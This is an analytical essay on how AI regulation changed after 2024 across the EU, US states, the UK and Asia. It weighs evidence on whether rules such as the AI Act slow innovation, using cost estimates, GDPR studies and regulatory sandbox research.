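In the table below, a government's rules count as tighter if companies now have binding duties that did not apply to them in 2024, and as looser if the government has removed, narrowed or delayed a duty. Bills that never passed count as no change. The EU's duties for general-purpose models count as a tightening because they did not yet apply in 2024, although lawmakers wrote them that year.

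The claim that rules moved instead of shrinking is right about advanced models and deepfakes, but mostly wrong about the software that banks and employers use to assess people. Outside South Korea, the new duties do little for the people being assessed. For example, a developer's report on biological weapons does not help someone in Denver or Dublin who was rejected by a hiring program.

| Place and subject | Since 2024 | Reason |
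|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Looser | Lawmakers delayed the duties by 12 to 16 months and narrowed some of them |
| EU, general-purpose models | Tighter | Duties began in August 2025, and the AI Office can enforce them |
| US federal government | Looser | Trump revoked the reporting duty, and testing is voluntary |
| California, New York and Illinois, frontier developers | Tighter | New laws on safety frameworks and incidents, with audits in Illinois; New York's starts in January 2027 |
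| Colorado, AI in important decisions | Looser | The state removed risk management and impact assessments from its law before they applied |
| UK, frontier developers | Unchanged | Testing is voluntary, and ministers have refused a general duty |
| Canada | Unchanged | The AI bill lapsed before it bound anyone |
| South Korea | Tighter | A general AI law is in force, though fines are low and on hold |
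| Japan | Unchanged | The new law asks for cooperation but has no penalties |
| India, synthetic media | Tighter | Platforms must label it and remove illegal material faster |
| India, other AI | Unchanged | The 2025 guidelines are voluntary |
| China | Tighter | Labelling became compulsory in 2025, and the government plans more legislation |

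## Whether AI rules slow innovation and sandboxes help it

Governments have mostly justified looser AI rules by saying the old ones would hold back innovation. The EU's high-risk duties are the main target of this complaint, but no company has yet had to follow them, so nobody can measure their effect directly. The available evidence is mostly cost forecasts and research on other rules, such as the GDPR.

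### What a high-risk system would cost

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, its *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* estimated that a developer would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements for one high-risk system, about 4 percent of the €170,000 it assumed an average AI system costs to develop. An outside assessment, if the system needed one, would add €3,000 to €7,500. An organisation using the system would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year, mainly on having a person oversee it.

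These figures leave out the cost of a quality management system, the written procedures for designing and testing products that the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to have. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), by the researchers behind the Commission's supporting study, estimates that setting one up costs €193,000 to €330,000 and maintaining it costs €71,400 a year. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) reports that Commission staff said including this cost would be "misleading" because most companies that make AI already have such a system.

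The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, did include it, and warned that one high-risk product could cost a small business up to €400,000 and that the Act could cost the European economy more than €30 billion by 2025. CEPS replied that the Center had reached the larger figure by applying a 17 percent compliance cost to all AI investment, although only about a tenth of AI systems would be high-risk. The 17 percent is also the cost for a company that met none of the law's requirements before it took effect. CEPS was defending its own study, but its objection is sound, because the Act exempts most AI from these duties.

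Already having a quality management system makes the most difference to small firms. Suppose a firm of ten people and a firm of 1,000 each develop one hiring tool, which needs no outside assessment. An employee costs about €80,000 a year at €40 an hour, the Commission's approximate labour cost for the information sector.

| Cost of the hiring tool | Total | Per employee, firm of ten | Per employee, firm of 1,000 |
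|---|---|---|---|
| Quality system already in place | €7,000 | €700 (0.9% of yearly payroll) | €7 (0.009%) |
| New quality system, low estimate | €200,000 | €20,000 (25%) | €200 (0.25%) |
| New quality system, high estimate | €337,000 | €33,700 (42%) | €337 (0.42%) |
| Yearly upkeep of the quality system | €71,400 | €7,140 (9%) | €71 (0.09%) |

A small firm starting from nothing might well drop the product, while the larger one would barely notice the cost. The Commission's assumption is plausible for a maker of medical devices, which needs a quality system under other laws, but less so for a ten-person software start-up. The real gap is probably smaller than the one in the table, because a quality system for 1,000 people costs more to run than one for ten. The Digital Omnibus also lets more small firms use a simplified quality system, though the Commission did not estimate how much each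 would save.

Some of the 2021 forecasts already look low. The Commission assumed that auditing a quality system would cost €1,000 to €2,000 a day, but the certification company BSI (2025) charges €2,390. Inflation may explain part of the difference, and one company's price list doesn't show what others charge.

### What the Omnibus was supposed to save

The *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimates that the European Commission's AI proposals would save €297 million to €433 million a year, almost all of it for companies. The estimates rest on simple multiplication, and lawmakers did not adopt all of the measures as proposed.

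| Proposal | How the Commission reached its figure | Yearly saving | What the final law did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay the high-risk duties | Avoid a 34% increase in costs of €200–600 million | €68–204 million | Delayed them to fixed dates |
| End companies' duty on AI literacy | €1,000 for each of 222,750 companies | €222.75 million | Kept a weaker duty |
| Simplify documents for small mid-caps | €2,000 for each of 1,250 companies | €2.5 million | Adopted |
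| Stop registering systems that companies judge not to be high-risk | €100 for each of 1,485 companies | €148,500 | Kept registration with fewer details |
| Move some supervision to the AI Office | 62 fewer officials across the EU | €3.7 million | Adopted with exceptions |

The 34 percent figure comes from a survey with 44 responses, nearly half of them from companies with more than 750 employees. Companies were asked to estimate how much more compliance would cost without harmonised standards, but two-fifths gave no figure. The average is 34 percent only if those companies are counted as expecting no increase. Without them, it is about 57 percent, which would put the saving from the delay at €113 million to €340 million a year. Companies that wanted a delay also had a reason to give high estimates, so the true figure could be above or below 34 percent.

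The Commission had wanted to save each company about €100 by dropping the public record of systems that companies exempt from the high-risk rules, but campaigners fought to keep it. A cost that small can't have affected many decisions about whether to build an AI product.

None of these estimates measures innovation. A company that spends less on compliance might hire an engineer or pay its shareholders more. The Commission presented the saving from the delay as a yearly amount, but it ends when the duties start. The larger figure of up to €5 billion by 2029, from the European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025), covers changes to several digital laws and provides little information about AI.

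### What happened after the GDPR

The GDPR is the closest large precedent, because it put new duties on digital companies across the EU from a known date, 25 May 2018. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the law drove out about a third of available apps, and that the number of new ones fell by half in the following quarters. In their model of the app market, the GDPR reduced both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run.

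Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that this study had no comparison group. Apple's App Store, whose developers also had to follow the GDPR, had no similar collapse. Google had meanwhile begun its first large removal of outdated apps. The Play Store lost more than 116,000 apps on one day in late March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR applied.

Apple's store is an imperfect comparison too, because Apple had always removed old apps and had fewer left to remove. Google also removed some apps for breaking its privacy rules, which it may have enforced more strictly because of the GDPR. Even so, the law probably drove out far fewer than a third of apps. The fall in new apps is harder to attribute to a clean-up, although Google had also tightened its review of new apps. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* adds that apps became less intrusive,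 a benefit to weigh against the lost apps.

Research on investment has better comparisons. In *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018) compared young technology companies in the EU with those in the United States and elsewhere. They used the investment databases Crunchbase and VentureXpert, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds*. A press release on PR Newswire reported relative falls in the EU of 26.1 percent in the number of monthly deals and 33.8 percent in the average amount per deal. Wagman received support from Data Catalyst, an organisation that promoted the results.

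The published version, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, found the largest falls among newer, data-related and consumer-facing companies. A privacy law should affect those companies most, so the pattern makes the GDPR a more likely cause. But the figures measure a gap between regions, so they can exaggerate Europe's loss. If an investor moves one deal from Berlin to Boston, the gap widens by two deals although Europe has lost only one. The study also covers only the short run, when companies and investors were still learning what the law required.

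In *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) also compared industries that rely heavily on data with industries that don't, in both Europe and the United States, from 2014 to 2019. A general slowdown in Europe would have hit both kinds of industry, so it couldn't explain a fall in only one. In data-heavy European industries, funding rounds with American investors but no EU investors fell by 19.2 percent relative to the comparison groups. This is good evidence that the GDPR discouraged some foreign investors, but it doesn't show that total investment fell by the same amount, because European investors may have replaced some of the Americans.

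Jia and her colleagues found that the GDPR had a much smaller effect on investment between its adoption in 2016 and its start in 2018 than afterwards. If investors treat the AI Act the same way, most of any effect will appear after the high-risk duties begin in December 2027.

### Rules that start at 50 employees

*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and van Reenen, 2023) studies French labour law, which requires companies that reach 50 employees to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. If such duties discourage growth, companies just below the threshold should innovate less, because a successful invention might push them over it.

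The French data fit this prediction. The share of companies that innovate drops sharply just below 50 employees. Companies of that size also increase innovation less when demand grows in their export markets, which is a stronger test because they don't control that demand. Aghion and colleagues estimate that the rules act like a 2.6 percent tax on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7 percent. They found the decline only in minor improvements, not in radical inventions, which they identified partly by how often later patents cited them.

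The French study concerns labour law, while the AI Act's main high-risk duties depend on what a system does, not on how many people its developer employs. But the Omnibus gives companies with fewer than 750 employees lighter documentation rules and lower maximum fines, so a growing company can lose that relief by hiring more people. The study therefore gives some support to ITIF's argument against different rules for small firms. The effect is likely to be weaker under the AI Act, because the relief covers only part of the Act, while a French company that hires its fiftieth employee takes on many duties at once.

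### Patents after the AI Act

In *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, published in July 2026, Tomić and Dragičević used 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office to compare trends before and after the GDPR, the European Green Deal and the AI Act. They also built a "synthetic" EU, a weighted mix of other countries meant to show how patenting would have developed without the new rules.

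European innovation did not fall in absolute terms after any of the three policies. The EU did better than the United States in AI patents, and more AI inventors moved from the US to the EU than the other way. Privacy patents fell relative to those in other countries, but the number of high-quality ones rose. In a separate calculation, the strictness of regulation explained only about 2 percent of the gap between the EU and the US in research spending as a share of GDP. Tomić and Dragičević attribute the gap mainly to capital markets, the mix of industries and public research funding.

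These results count against the claim that regulation explains most of Europe's lag in technology, but they don't show that the AI Act is harmless. The main high-risk duties have never applied, and AI patents were likely to grow during a worldwide boom. The EU also spent heavily on chips and digital research over the same period, so the study can't separate the Act's effect from that of the subsidies. Patents also count only inventions, so they don't show whether the Act discouraged founders from starting companies.

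### The evidence from the FCA's sandbox

Supporters of sandboxes have better data. In *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2020), Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues studied the first five groups of companies in the Financial Conduct Authority's sandbox, which entered between November 2016 and April 2019. They compared companies that had already entered with those that would enter later. Until July 2018, for example, a company admitted that month could serve as a comparison for one admitted in November 2016.

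Companies raised 15 percent more capital in the two years after entering the sandbox, an increase of about $700,000, and were 50 percent more likely to raise any. A second comparison, with similar companies that never took part, gave almost the same increase in capital. About 75 percent of the participants were still operating at the time of the study, compared with 60 percent of the similar companies.

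The FCA accepted 118 of 375 applicants, selecting for real innovation and a well-prepared test plan, so its participants may have been better companies to begin with. Comparing them with later entrants removes much of this problem, because both groups passed the same selection. It doesn't account for timing, because a company may apply once its product is nearly ready, which is also when investors become interested. Cornelli and colleagues warn that entry was not random. A comparison with applicants that were narrowly rejected would be more convincing, but the FCA doesn't publish their names.

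Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, studied the same five groups and found weaker evidence that the sandbox helped the companies in it. These companies did better than similar outsiders, but not measurably better after the sandbox than before it. The FCA may therefore have picked good companies without improving them much. But the fundraising comparison covers only 38 participants and 38 outsiders, so it could easily miss a 15 percent gain.

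Hellmann and colleagues did find that after one start-up joined the sandbox, more start-ups entered the same industry and raised more money. These start-ups may have learned from the participant what the regulator would accept. The companies that applied to the sandbox may also have come from industries that were about to grow anyway.

Neither study shows what happens when a government suspends a law. The FCA sandbox works mostly through advice and supervision, so participants learn how to meet the normal rules and can then apply for permanent authorisation. The gains were larger for small and young companies and smaller for those whose chief executive had a background in financial law, which suggests that help with the rules mattered. In Britain's planned statutory sandbox, a company could finish a successful trial and still find its product illegal if the government had not changed the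 law. Investors might give little weight to a trial with such an uncertain outcome.

A statutory sandbox could also help more than the FCA's did, because it can permit trials that the law doesn't yet allow, such as those of delivery robots. These trials pose a greater risk to the public, and the financial studies can't be used to estimate it. They measure investment, survival and growth, and Cornelli and colleagues write that it was too early to assess the effect on consumers.

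### Whether clear rules raise adoption

Surveys suggest that many companies have more trouble understanding the AI Act than finding the resources to comply with it. When the Commission asked small and medium-sized firms what made compliance hard, the most common answer was uncertainty about the law's scope and which rules apply, at 30 percent, followed by access to standards and guidance, at 18 percent. Only 12 percent named a lack of resources, and 8 percent named bureaucracy or duplicated procedures. In another survey, which had 44 responses, 75 percent named ambiguous requirements and a lack of guidance.

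These answers describe problems with a law rather than reasons for avoiding AI, and a company may call a rule unclear when it mainly dislikes the cost. Still, they are a better argument for providing guidance and finishing the standards than for removing duties. Many British businesses also blame regulatory hurdles for their reluctance to adopt AI, even though Britain has no general AI law.

The AI Act also can't explain much of the present difference in AI adoption between large and small firms. The European Commission cites Eurostat figures showing that 41 percent of large companies in the EU use AI, compared with 13.5 percent of all companies with at least ten employees. The high-risk duties had not started when these figures were collected, and the Commission expects them to cover only 5 to 15 percent of AI systems. Abolishing the high-risk rules would not change the choice facing an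 accountant who wants software to sort invoices.

There is less evidence that regulation increases adoption. The Commission predicted in 2021 that the AI Act would raise trust and therefore use, but this is weak evidence because the Commission had proposed the law itself. A broader version of the idea in economics, the Porter hypothesis, is that well-designed rules push companies to innovate. Tomić and Dragičević report some empirical support for this, but the stronger claim that the innovation more than covers the cost of compliance remains disputed. The FCA sandbox offers indirect evidence that clear rules help, since its participants attracted investors while most of the usual rules stayed in place.

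### What data from 2027 and 2028 could show

The case for lighter rules is strongest for small developers that would have to build a quality management system from scratch. A broad digital law can probably also discourage some foreign investment, at least in its first year or so. Neither finding shows that the AI Act has slowed innovation in Europe, or that delaying it will bring investment back. The evidence is enough to justify helping small firms and speeding up work on standards, but not removing protections from everyone.

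Researchers will be able to run a much better test once the EU's hiring and credit rules start on 2 December 2027. They could count new hiring and credit products in the EU and the US, and compare them with new business software that the rules don't cover, such as tools for scheduling meetings. If the rules hold back innovation, EU launches of hiring and credit products should fall relative to US launches of the same products and to launches of the uncovered software.

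Developers have a reason to launch before the rules take effect, because systems already on sale are exempt. Suppose they would normally launch 100 hiring tools in each of 2027 and 2028, but bring 30 of the 2028 launches forward to 2027. Launches would fall from 130 in 2027 to 70 in 2028, even though the two-year total would still be 200. Researchers should therefore add the two years together before concluding that the rules prevented any launches.

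Total AI investment would be a poor measure of how AI rules affect innovation. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) shows that IT infrastructure took 65 percent of European AI venture capital in 2025, but only 28 percent when only the 27 EU members were counted. One very large data centre deal could hide a fall in funding for hundreds of small developers. The number and typical size of deals would be more informative, particularly for companies with fewer than 50 employees.

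The Commission could also replace its cost forecasts with real figures by asking developers in 2028 what they spent on each duty. A ten-person firm's answer would show whether €7,000 or €200,000 was closer to what it spent. To measure the benefit, researchers could submit the same invented job applications to exempt hiring tools and to new ones that follow the rules, then compare how fairly they treat equally qualified applicants. Newer tools might be fairer for other reasons, so the comparison should use products of similar age.

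Britain could learn more from its statutory sandbox than the FCA's scheme allowed. If more companies qualify than the sandbox can take, officials could admit them by lottery and follow both those admitted and those left out. They would need to track injuries, complaints and wrong decisions as well as money raised. In the EU, the Commission doesn't plan to evaluate the AI Act until 2029, so someone will have to collect baseline figures before December 2027.
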